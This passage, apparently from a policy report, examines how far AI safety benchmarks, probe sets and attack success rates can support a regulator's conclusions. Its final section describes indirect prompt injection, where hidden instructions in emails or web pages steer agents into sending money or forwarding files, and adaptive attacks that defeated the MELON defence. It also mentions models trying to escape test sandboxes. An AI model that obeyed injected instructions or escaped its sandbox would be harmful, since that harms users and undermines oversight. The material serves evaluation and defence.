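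The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators how to make that argument. They should write down whether a benchmark measures the capability directly, predicts a real outcome, or is merely related to the capability in concept. In the last case they should draw on expert knowledge and on scenarios of misuse to support the link. The best support would come from an *uplift study*, which compares what people can do with the model's help and what they can do with, say, an internet search. If the models with higher quiz scores also gave people more help in such studies, a regulator would have a reason to take the quiz seriously. (Whether the help would lead to actual harm is a further question.)

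Uplift studies take time, which evaluators often don't have. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, got four business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. A quiz is much easier to fit into four days than a trial with human beginners. The International Network warns that automation creates a similar pressure to measure what a machine can score rather than what the tester wanted to know.

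### How designers defend their benchmarks

Benchmark designers often don't argue that their tests are valid. Bean and colleagues narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conference series down to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a test of language models. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its conclusions. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 31.2 percent compared the test with a more realistic setting. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

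About 78 percent of the reviewed papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of disputed concepts. Tests of alignment often had this problem, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as one example. The choice of questions can also distort a score. Because students sit AIME, a mathematics exam, without a calculator, its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers, a weakness of language models.

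These percentages describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. The review also leaves out many tests that companies write for themselves. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, a regulator can't assume that somebody has checked a well-known benchmark's validity.

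Researchers can also check validity after testing by comparing scores across many tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticises the habit of reporting benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. It proposes a statistical model that infers underlying capabilities from many scores while accounting for both AI model size and measurement error. On a public leaderboard, this method did better than older ones that accounted for only one of these factors.

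The best model at one capability is not always the best at another. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down an index that combines many benchmarks. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Using the mathematics scores to judge skill with software would have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

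*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2026, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft says evaluators should state what each benchmark measures and whether it is only a proxy, and should not generalise the results beyond the benchmark's scope. Benchmarks work best for structured tasks with checkable answers, and less well where a human is involved. By that standard, the biology quiz is a poor fit for a rule about helping people, although providers do not have to follow the guidance.

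### Nearly 200,000 questions and the EU's list

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how much an EU regulator could learn from the best-known benchmarks. They took 13 capabilities and 9 propensities from the Code, including offensive hacking and a tendency towards lawlessness. Then they collected 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks and recorded which of the 22 items each question tested.

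More than half of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Another 58,492 came from BBQ, a test for social bias. The rest came from CommonsenseQA, BIG-Bench Hard, Humanity's Last Exam and TruthfulQA, a short set designed to elicit false statements.

Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the whole collection. To choose a model, the researchers had human experts label a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark, and compared their labels with those of three models. Gemini agreed best with the experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

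| Item on the Code's list | Questions that test it, according to the AI judge |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (to present made-up information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
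| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions were about hallucination and 31.2 percent were about unreliable performance. Each benchmark counts equally in these averages, whatever its length. A question can have several labels, so the two percentages can't be added together.

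The large question counts are less impressive than they look. MMLU supplied most of the hallucination questions because the judge counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing an answer with making one up. The questions labelled as tests of misalignment mostly ask about ethical theories. The judge also labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. The researchers count this as a strength of that benchmark, but a labelling error seems more likely, because it is hard to see how expert exam questions could reveal such a tendency.

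The same problem affects the study's totals for whole categories of risk. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities contribute to which risk, so the researchers drew up their own mapping. By their count, 88.2 percent of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, 1.7 percent on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8 percent on cyber offence and 0.4 percent on loss of control. But nearly all the questions counted under manipulation are about hallucination and bias, and a model that gets an exam question wrong has not shown that it can manipulate anyone. So although manipulation has by far the best coverage of the four risks, the questions have very little validity as a measure of it.

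The zeros are probably right, although the check on the judge doesn't confirm this. If the collection has no questions about self-replication, the sample of 597 has none either, so the experts could not test whether the judge would recognise one.

### The tests that the study left out

A developer could fairly object that tests for social bias aren't used to find out whether a model can copy itself. Prandi and colleagues knew of more relevant tests. Their survey of developers' documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic had both used one from SecureBio, but it is not among the six tests. They excluded coding tests because they saw little direct relevance to safety, a doubtful choice when two of the items are hacking and automated AI research. They also mention confidential evaluations by outside groups such as METR.

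The objection defeats the broadest reading of the result, that developers fail to test for these capabilities. OpenAI has tested Astra for AI self-improvement, and Anthropic has assessed whether its models could replace its own research staff. Both evaluations are directly relevant to a row where the table has a zero. The study is sometimes worded as if it supported the broadest reading.

A provider can report excellent results on tens of thousands of public benchmark questions without offering any real evidence about the severe risks on the Code's list. This matters when a provider uses lightweight benchmarks to argue that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" and needs no external evaluators. An official should check how many of the questions concern those risks.

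Prandi and colleagues answer the objection by pointing out that they studied the evidence companies make public. If the specialised tests are confidential, outsiders can't judge their validity or compare two companies that used different ones. This is a good reply for the public and researchers, but a weaker one for the EU's AI Office, which can now demand the documents and test the model itself.

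### Questions the model has seen before

Even a well-chosen probe stops measuring ability if the model has already seen the answer. *Contamination* means that the model's training data included test items or close variants of them, so a right answer may come from memory. Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. One of their examples is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which models did markedly better than on a new set of similar questions. According to Prandi and colleagues, OpenAI has confirmed that GPT-4's training included data from GSM8K.

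Contamination matters more for some claims than for others. If a provider says its model can't do something, leaked answers make the test of that claim stricter, since the model failed despite having had a chance to memorise them. If the claim is that a model has improved, or is better than a rival, leaked answers can make scores differ when capability doesn't. Safeguard probes are the most worrying case for a regulator. A provider that trains its model to refuse a published list of harmful requests may get a perfect record on that list while the model still complies with other wordings of the same requests.

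Evaluators usually keep some questions secret so that developers can't gain an advantage from seeing them. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI and funded by OpenAI. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, Tier 4, along with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If this access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of those 28 (25 percent) and 11 of the 20 withheld problems (55 percent). The difference is not statistically significant, and with so few problems the check could have missed a small advantage, but a large one is unlikely.

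Testers can also rebuild a test from newer material, as OpenAI did with the browser-hacking test ExploitBench. Astra's score fell from 100 percent to 39 percent on a version without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch. Memory probably explains part of the drop, but the newer vulnerabilities may also have been harder to exploit, and the two scores alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

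A model with internet access can look up answers during the test, which is why NIST's draft, as Smith notes, treats this setting as particularly consequential. Internet access matters less when the questions are private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes runs in which models could search the web freely, because reading mathematics papers is allowed and the problems are not online.

Bordoloi (2026) reports that NIST launched a programme in August that lets developers test models on secret data the models have not seen. It starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it won't yet help an official worried about hacking or weapons.

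### Scores at the ceiling

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 percent and GPT-5.4 Pro 38 percent. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had 88 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI then declared the tier *saturated*, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates the strongest models.

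The first and last of these scores come from different lists of problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, an online reference site, a revised version in June 2026 had 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public, and Epoch AI calculates the main scores on the private ones. That leaves 41 problems, and 97.6 percent is consistent with solving 40 of them. Because the list changed, the exact size of the rise is uncertain, but the change can't explain a rise from solving almost none of the problems to solving almost all of them.

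A saturated test is still good evidence that a capability is present. Astra can solve research-level mathematics problems of this kind, whatever later models score. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) accept this kind of existence proof even for a model that outsiders can reach only through its developer's service, but they are much more cautious about using such models for general evaluation or for comparisons.

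Saturation makes it impossible to rank models by their scores. Fable 5 scored 88 percent, or 36 of the 41 problems, and Astra solved all but one, so a later model can beat Astra's score by only one problem. Two future models that both solve all 41 would have identical scores even if one were far more capable than the other.

Thresholds have a similar problem. Suppose a regulator had treated a score of 50 percent on Tier 4 as a warning sign. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10 percent, and by June Fable 5 scored 88 percent. A company that assessed its models twice a year could have gone from far below the threshold to far above it between assessments. The regulator also cannot raise the threshold to catch the next dangerous step, because the test has almost no harder problems left.

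Whether a test is saturated can depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 99.9 percent with one set-up and 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The benchmark's organisers cautioned that saturating it doesn't prove general intelligence, because its closed, predictable puzzles lack the real world's open-ended complexity.

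Epoch AI has responded with harder problems. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham presents 68 mathematical questions that were still open in August 2026, so no solution could have leaked into training data at the time. A model must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. Testers can do something similar for hacking by looking for security holes that nobody has reported. It is much harder to see how they could do it for biological weapons, because a list of unsolved problems would itself be dangerous.

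### Hacking tests that models have outgrown

In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* described both problems, saturation and weak validity, in the same set of tests. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that his company's AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human experts. By the end of 2025, the company considered these benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so it has an interest in dismissing the benchmarks, but the leading models have nearly outgrown AISI's suite as well.

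Full marks still prove that a model can do the tasks, so "useless" is too strong. Slater's more important criticism is that many older benchmarks consist of isolated exercises, such as a staged challenge with a known solution or a search for a security hole that somebody has already fixed. An attacker in a real company's network has to combine many such steps and get past security controls. Slater thinks the field is still far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. A perfect or middling score on the exercises therefore leaves a regulator unsure about the large-scale attacks that the Code covers.

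Newer tests come closer to those attacks. In June, the testing company Irregular released a benchmark in which models try to run code on someone else's machine, gain higher privileges and reach a restricted network. Slater wants tests to also measure how much effort and money an attack takes, in environments that resemble working systems. But models have become better at trying to break out of the isolated environments where testers run them. Making those environments more realistic, for instance by connecting them to live systems, also makes an escape more harmful.

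US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models. Secrecy should keep the test questions out of training data for longer, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the questions measure the ability to carry out an attack.

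## How rare a failure a finite probe set can rule out

If the thousand probes measure what the rule names and the scorer judged every response correctly, the regulator has 1,000 genuine passes. The provider wants to use them to draw a conclusion about 10 million requests a day. Medical statisticians worked on the same problem long ago, for small drug trials in which no patient had a bad reaction.

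### The ceiling that a clean record sets

Let p be the chatbot's failure rate, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen relevant request gets working attack code. A single probe then passes with probability 1 − p. If the probes are independent random draws from those requests, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a clean record very unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against high rates. To put a number on this, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean record would turn up only 5 percent of the time:

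(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for early tests of new treatments. They warn against calling a treatment harmless just because a few patients had no side effects.

For 1,000 clean probes, the formula gives 0.299 percent. The answer is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. For 1,000 probes, this approximation gives 0.3 percent.

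At 10 million relevant requests a day, a failure rate of 0.3 percent means about 30,000 responses with working attack code every day. The chatbot's true failure rate may be zero, but the clean record can't rule out any rate below 0.3 percent. A chatbot with 10,000 failures a day would pass all 1,000 probes 37 percent of the time, and one with 1,000 failures a day would pass them 90 percent of the time.

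The 0.3 percent ceiling has "95 percent confidence" because a chatbot with a higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that this chatbot's failure rate is below 0.3 percent may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what the regulator had reason to believe before the test.

To lower the ceiling to one failure a day, the tester would need to run about 30 million probes without seeing a failure. The chatbot receives that many relevant requests in three days.

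The usual plus-or-minus error bar cannot replace this calculation, because its formula gives a margin of zero when every probe passes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against these error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

### How much a clean record is worth

Drug regulators already use the 3/n rule. When doctors report a side effect that never appeared in a medicine's trials, the European Commission's 2009 guideline on product information for medicines requires the manufacturer to assume the highest rate consistent with those trials. If 3,600 people took part, that rate is 3/3,600, or one in 1,200, and the side effect counts as "rare". On the same scale, 1,000 probes that produced no attack code would give a rate of 3/1,000, which counts as "uncommon" (between one in 1,000 and one in 100). The guideline also tells manufacturers not to claim that specific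 side effects are absent.

Clean records have some value as evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared eight well-known AI safety test sets, with 250 to 2,100 prompts each. A tester needs 299 independent probes to have less than a 5 percent chance of missing a failure rate of 1 percent, and seven of the eight sets have that many. For a failure rate of 0.1 percent, the tester needs about 3,000, which none of the sets has.

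Kaur also relates the number of probes to the consequences of a wrong decision. Suppose a regulator doesn't know whether a model's failure rate is 1 percent or half that, and thinks releasing the worse model would be 100 times as bad as delaying the better one. The regulator should want 915 clean probes, so the provider's 1,000 would be enough. If the choice is between 0.01 percent and half that, the number rises to 92,097.

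Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent probes. An automated tester can certainly send more inputs than that, but it is harder to write 100,000 that are really different from one another.

### A thousand probes, or forty

Suppose the tester wrote 40 requests for attack code and used a language model to produce 25 versions of each. If the chatbot refuses the first version of a request because it recognises the topic, it will probably refuse the other 24 for the same reason. The resulting 1,000 passes would therefore be much weaker evidence than passes on 1,000 independent requests.

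Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of probes in a family and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 versions per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 1,000 probes count as about 294 independent ones and the ceiling rises from 0.3 percent to about 1 percent. Kaur notes that this correction is approximate. If the correlation is perfect, each family counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains. The tester then has 40 observations, and the ceiling is 7.2 percent.

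Nobody can estimate the correlation from a record with no failures, because every score in it is the same. The provider has to estimate it from a run that included some failures, perhaps with an earlier model, or assume a high value.

Counting repeated responses to the same prompt separately also makes the sample look larger than it is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its rewordings and all the responses to them as one unit. In one of its measurements, counting every response separately would have made the sample look more than a hundred times larger.

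When Anthropic tested Claude 2, an early model, on 328 harmful prompts, it sampled five responses to each, or 1,640 in all. It reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that readers can work out the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which someone estimating failures among users would need. Trials by human attackers also need careful counting, because an expert who sends a hundred messages, each adjusted to the last reply, has carried out one trial.

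### Probes that somebody picked

The formula also assumes that the tester drew the probes at random from the requests that the claim is about. For most probe sets, experts instead write the requests they think matter. Finding no failures on such a set gives no upper bound on the failure rate among users' requests unless something connects the probes to those requests.

Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries that real people sent to chatbots. The prompts in the sets were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. Those queries reflect only ordinary use, so the sets might still resemble real attackers' requests, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of such requests to compare them with.

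A provider could reply that its experts wrote harder requests than users send, so 0.3 percent is, if anything, too high. This is often plausible, but it rests on a judgement about the experts that the formula cannot support. The formula is invalid if the provider kept adjusting the model until it passed every request on the list, because the process could then only end with a clean record.

Random sampling also has a serious weakness, which is that it can miss rare malicious requests entirely. Suppose one relevant request in 10,000 comes from somebody who intends harm, for a total of 1,000 such requests a day. A random sample of 1,000 requests has a 90 percent chance of containing none of them. Even if all 1,000 malicious requests succeeded every day, the sample would probably show none of those failures. A regulator concerned about malicious users therefore needs a separate sample of their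 requests, with its own ceiling on the failure rate. Even that ceiling applies only to attackers who don't change their approach.

### How close each probe came to failing

A pass mark also doesn't show how near the model came to failing. Two chatbots might each give out attack code once in 1,000 requests on average. The first has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving it in response to any request, while the second always gives it for one request in 1,000 and never for the rest. Both are equally likely to pass a test of 1,000 randomly chosen requests, each sent once. But anyone willing to send the same request a few thousand times can get attack code from the first chatbot, while the second is safe until somebody finds a request that works and shares it.

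The two differ in how their elicitation probabilities are spread across requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures that haven't happened yet. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. Applied to the chatbot, their method goes like this:

1. The tester estimates the elicitation probability q of every probe, by sending the same input many times and counting how often attack code comes back.
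2. The tester converts each q into a score, −log(−log q), using natural logarithms. One in a million becomes −2.63, and one in 10,000 becomes −2.22.
3. The tester takes the ten highest scores and notes what share of all probes scored at least that high. With 1,000 probes, the share is about one in 1,000 for the top score and one in 100 for the tenth.
4. The tester plots the logarithm of the share against the score and fits a straight line to the ten points.
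5. To forecast the worst of 10 million requests, the tester extends the line to a share of one in 10 million, reads off the score there and converts it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. For many kinds of data, the share of cases above a high threshold shrinks by a constant factor each time the threshold rises by a fixed amount, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

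Here is an invented example. Suppose the worst of the thousand probes elicits attack code one time in 10,000, and the tenth worst one time in a million. If the tester sends each probe once, the record will almost certainly be clean. A line through those two points gives this forecast:

| Number of requests | Forecast elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
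| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |
| 10 million | 1 in 6 |

So a single day's requests would probably include one that gets attack code about once in every six tries. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of many requests succeeds when users send each one once. They found that this chance can be high even when no single request is very risky, because small chances add up.

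### How well the forecasts did

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without refusals write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results of simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. As a baseline, they used a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

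The line's forecasts of the worst query's elicitation probability were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 50. The bell curve's were off by 2.4, a factor of about 250. The line's forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases and the bell curve's in 72 percent. Underestimates matter more to a regulator than the average error, because they make a model look safer than it is.

An average error of a factor of 50 is still large. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, which is close enough to be useful. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000.

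In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence of instructions, because repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. A model can word the same instructions in many other ways, so this understates the risk that it will give them. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses to each query and checked for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. However, the probabilities in that test were larger, which leaves less room for large errors on a logarithmic scale.

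The method assumes that the test inputs and the inputs in deployment come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt their requests to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues state both assumptions and suggest building the test set from past usage or a small trial release. They tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation set. Going from 1,000 probes to 10 million requests is a factor of 10,000, and although they expect the line to hold that far, nobody has checked.

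### Where the straight line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on toxic messages from real users. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word, a much milder failure than producing working attack code. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all eleven models.

They give two reasons why this can happen. The tail of the scores may curve upwards, so that the worst cases get worse faster than a straight line allows, or the test set may lack a rare kind of input that turns up in use. Suppose that one relevant request in 100,000 is in a language in which the chatbot never learned to refuse. A sample of 1,000 probes has a 99 percent chance of containing no such request, while 10 million requests contain about 100. The ten highest scores would then come from other kinds of request,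 and a line through them could not predict what happens with this one, even if the tester drew the sample at random from the right distribution.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fixing this by training the model so that its worst failures do follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60. But a regulator can't assume that the developer of an ordinary model trained it this way.

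### Borrowing failures from an unsafe version

All of this would be easier if testers could measure very small elicitation probabilities with little compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first used brute-force sampling, putting 313 harmful questions, without jailbreaks, to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 random responses to each question, 74 percent of the questions got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the corresponding figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

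Another AI model scored the responses, and there were so many that even rare scoring mistakes matter. If the scorer wrongly labeled one in 10,000 harmless responses as harmful, 63 percent of questions would get at least one false alarm. Olmo's low figure suggests the scorer was better than that, at least on Olmo's responses, but some of the 74 percent may still be scoring errors.

Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* to avoid drawing 10,000 responses every time. They make an unsafe version of the model, which is less likely to refuse, by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity. They draw responses from this version, where harmful answers are common, and use weights to correct for the difference between the two models. Each harmful response's weight is the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the unsafe version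 would. Harmless responses count as zero, and the estimate is the average of these values over all responses.

Suppose the unsafe version writes a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original writes it one time in 100,000. Each time the unsafe version writes that answer, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. On average this gives the original's correct failure rate, provided that the unsafe version can produce everything the original can. The estimates become erratic if the two versions differ too much, so the researchers blend the unsafe version with the original, or let the original take over after the first few words.

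Importance sampling matched the brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With it, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. At that rate, a tester who sampled 500 responses in the ordinary way would see no failures 95 percent of the time.

They also used the more efficient method to test how much wording matters. Another model reworded 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewording. Rewordings are therefore less interchangeable than they look, and a probe set that includes many of them may provide more evidence than the most pessimistic correction for families suggests. But the result from a single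 wording is weak evidence of how safely a model handles a topic.

Finally, Angell and colleagues tested whether their estimates carry over to questions the tester hasn't tried. They split the 7,725 rewordings at random and used 30 percent as an evaluation set. From these they predicted how likely the worst question in groups drawn from the other 70 percent was to exceed various levels of risk. The predictions were close, but the test was easy. Because each question had 25 rewordings and the split was random, almost every "unseen" question had other versions of itself in the evaluation set. The unseen set was also little more than twice as large as the evaluation set. The test shows that the estimates carry over to new wordings of familiar questions, but not that they carry over to 10 million requests on whatever users think of.

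### Who can run these estimates

Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights. Few outsiders have those for a commercial model, but the EU's AI Office can request them under its new powers, so it could make such estimates itself or hire someone to make them.

Outsiders who can only send prompts have fewer options. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. They find prompts that produce moderately bad responses, search near those for prompts that produce worse ones, and multiply the probabilities of the stages together. They needed as few as 200 evaluations on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On those two models, the failure they studied was an excessively long answer, which wastes computing power but harms nobody. A mathematical procedure generated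 the prompts from random numbers, so the results are useful for comparing models but, as the researchers stress, not for estimating how often real users would see the problem.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) is about even smaller probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling is impractical. The chatbot's regulator would need estimates in that range, because a failure rate of one in a million would still mean ten failures a day.

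### Tasks with several steps

So far, "failure" has meant a single bad response. A large cyberattack takes many steps, and an AI agent can retry each one repeatedly. Testers often split such a task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared position before each one, and record whether the agent reaches it.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) used published results in which two early Gemini models each failed ten times at all four milestones of a task. They calculated how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. The answer is at least 169 attempts if every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

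The gap is large because an agent that has to start over after a failure needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps its progress needs only four in total. Hacking is often closer to the second case, since a stolen password usually still works the next day. A regulator can't tell from the scores which answer applies, so the provider has to explain what an attacker loses when an attempt fails. Both answers also assume that the prepared starting positions are no harder than the ones an agent would reach by itself, which the test doesn't check.

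### The number and what has to stand beside it

If the thousand probes were independent random draws from the relevant requests, a regulator may write down the following: with 95 percent confidence, fewer than three in 1,000 requests of this kind get working attack code under the settings of the test. Next to that should be the number of failures a day that the ceiling allows, because "0.3 percent" sounds reassuring and "up to 30,000 a day" does not. The figure changes quickly if the record differs from the ideal:

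| What the provider's record turns out to contain | Ceiling on the failure rate | Failures a day at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent random requests, no failures | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| The same, but the scorer notices only 80% of real failures | 0.37% | 37,000 |
| The same, with a perfect scorer and one failure | 0.47% | 47,000 |
| 40 families of 25 rewordings, correlation 0.1, no failures | about 1% | 100,000 |
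| 40 families of 25 rewordings, perfect correlation, no failures | 7.2% | 720,000 |
| Requests that experts picked, no failures | none | unknown |

The provider therefore has to state how it chose the probes, how many separate families they form, how many responses it drew for each, how often its scorer misses a real failure, and exactly what it counted as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by the volume of requests in the same way, and the gaps between the models it tested changed with the definition of failure. No ceiling covers a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, or kinds of failure that the scorer wasn't designed to detect. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses the second problem.

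Whether 30,000 failures a day is acceptable depends on what the attack code can do, and neither the EU's Code nor California's law sets a number. A regulator might accept that rate if the attack code only repeats what any search engine would find. For instructions that could kill thousands of people, even one failure a day would be too many, and no realistic number of clean probes could rule out that rate. In such cases, Kaur recommends that the provider state in its report that probes can't rule out an unacceptable failure rate and name the other evidence it relies on.

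## Fixed attack sets and attackers who adapt

The tester sent the chatbot the provider's thousand requests for attack code without trying to trick it, and moved on to the next request whenever it refused. Someone determined to get the code will reword the request, try again and learn from every refusal. The provider's fourth premise was that such people won't find inputs that work better than those on the list. The ceiling on the failure rate doesn't apply to people who adapt this way.

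Many providers also run a *fixed attack set*, a set of adversarial inputs written in advance and not adjusted to the system under test. The result is usually an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. An *adaptive attacker*, by contrast, studies the system's defences and changes the attack in response.

### What adversarial pressure consists of

The EU's Code of Practice calls for safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". To judge whether they are, a regulator needs to know how much pressure the tester applied. That pressure depends on what the attacker knows, how many attempts the attacker gets, and whether the attacker may change the attack after seeing the defence at work.

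*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. An attacker may see only the model's answers, as a customer does, see the probabilities behind them as well, or hold the weights and observe the model's internal state. Knowing how the defence works also helps. MELON, one of the defences attacked in the paper, relies on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The paper's automated attack succeeded against MELON 76 percent of the time without any information about it and 95 percent of the time with full details.

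MELON is a defense against *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim rather than the attacker. Much of the best evidence on adaptive attackers concerns this threat, because testers can check automatically whether the agent followed the hidden instructions, for example by sending money or forwarding a file.

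The number of attempts can also greatly change the result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI, tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* gives an average success rate of 57 percent for a single try and 80 percent within 25 tries. If every try at every task had a 57 percent chance of success, at least one of 25 tries would almost always succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder to induce than others.

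VentureBeat reports similar figures from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, an attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on one attempt and 78.6 percent within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1 percent. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A provider could truthfully quote any of these numbers as the model's attack success rate.

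CAISI also measured what happens when attackers can adapt their attacks. Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had resisted known attacks much better than the previous version, and the strongest of them succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK's AISI then developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the tasks and tested them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time.

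The thousand requests in the provider's record score as low as possible on all three quantities. Their author used no knowledge of the chatbot's defences, sent each request once and changed nothing afterwards.

### Ten weak attacks and one strong attacker

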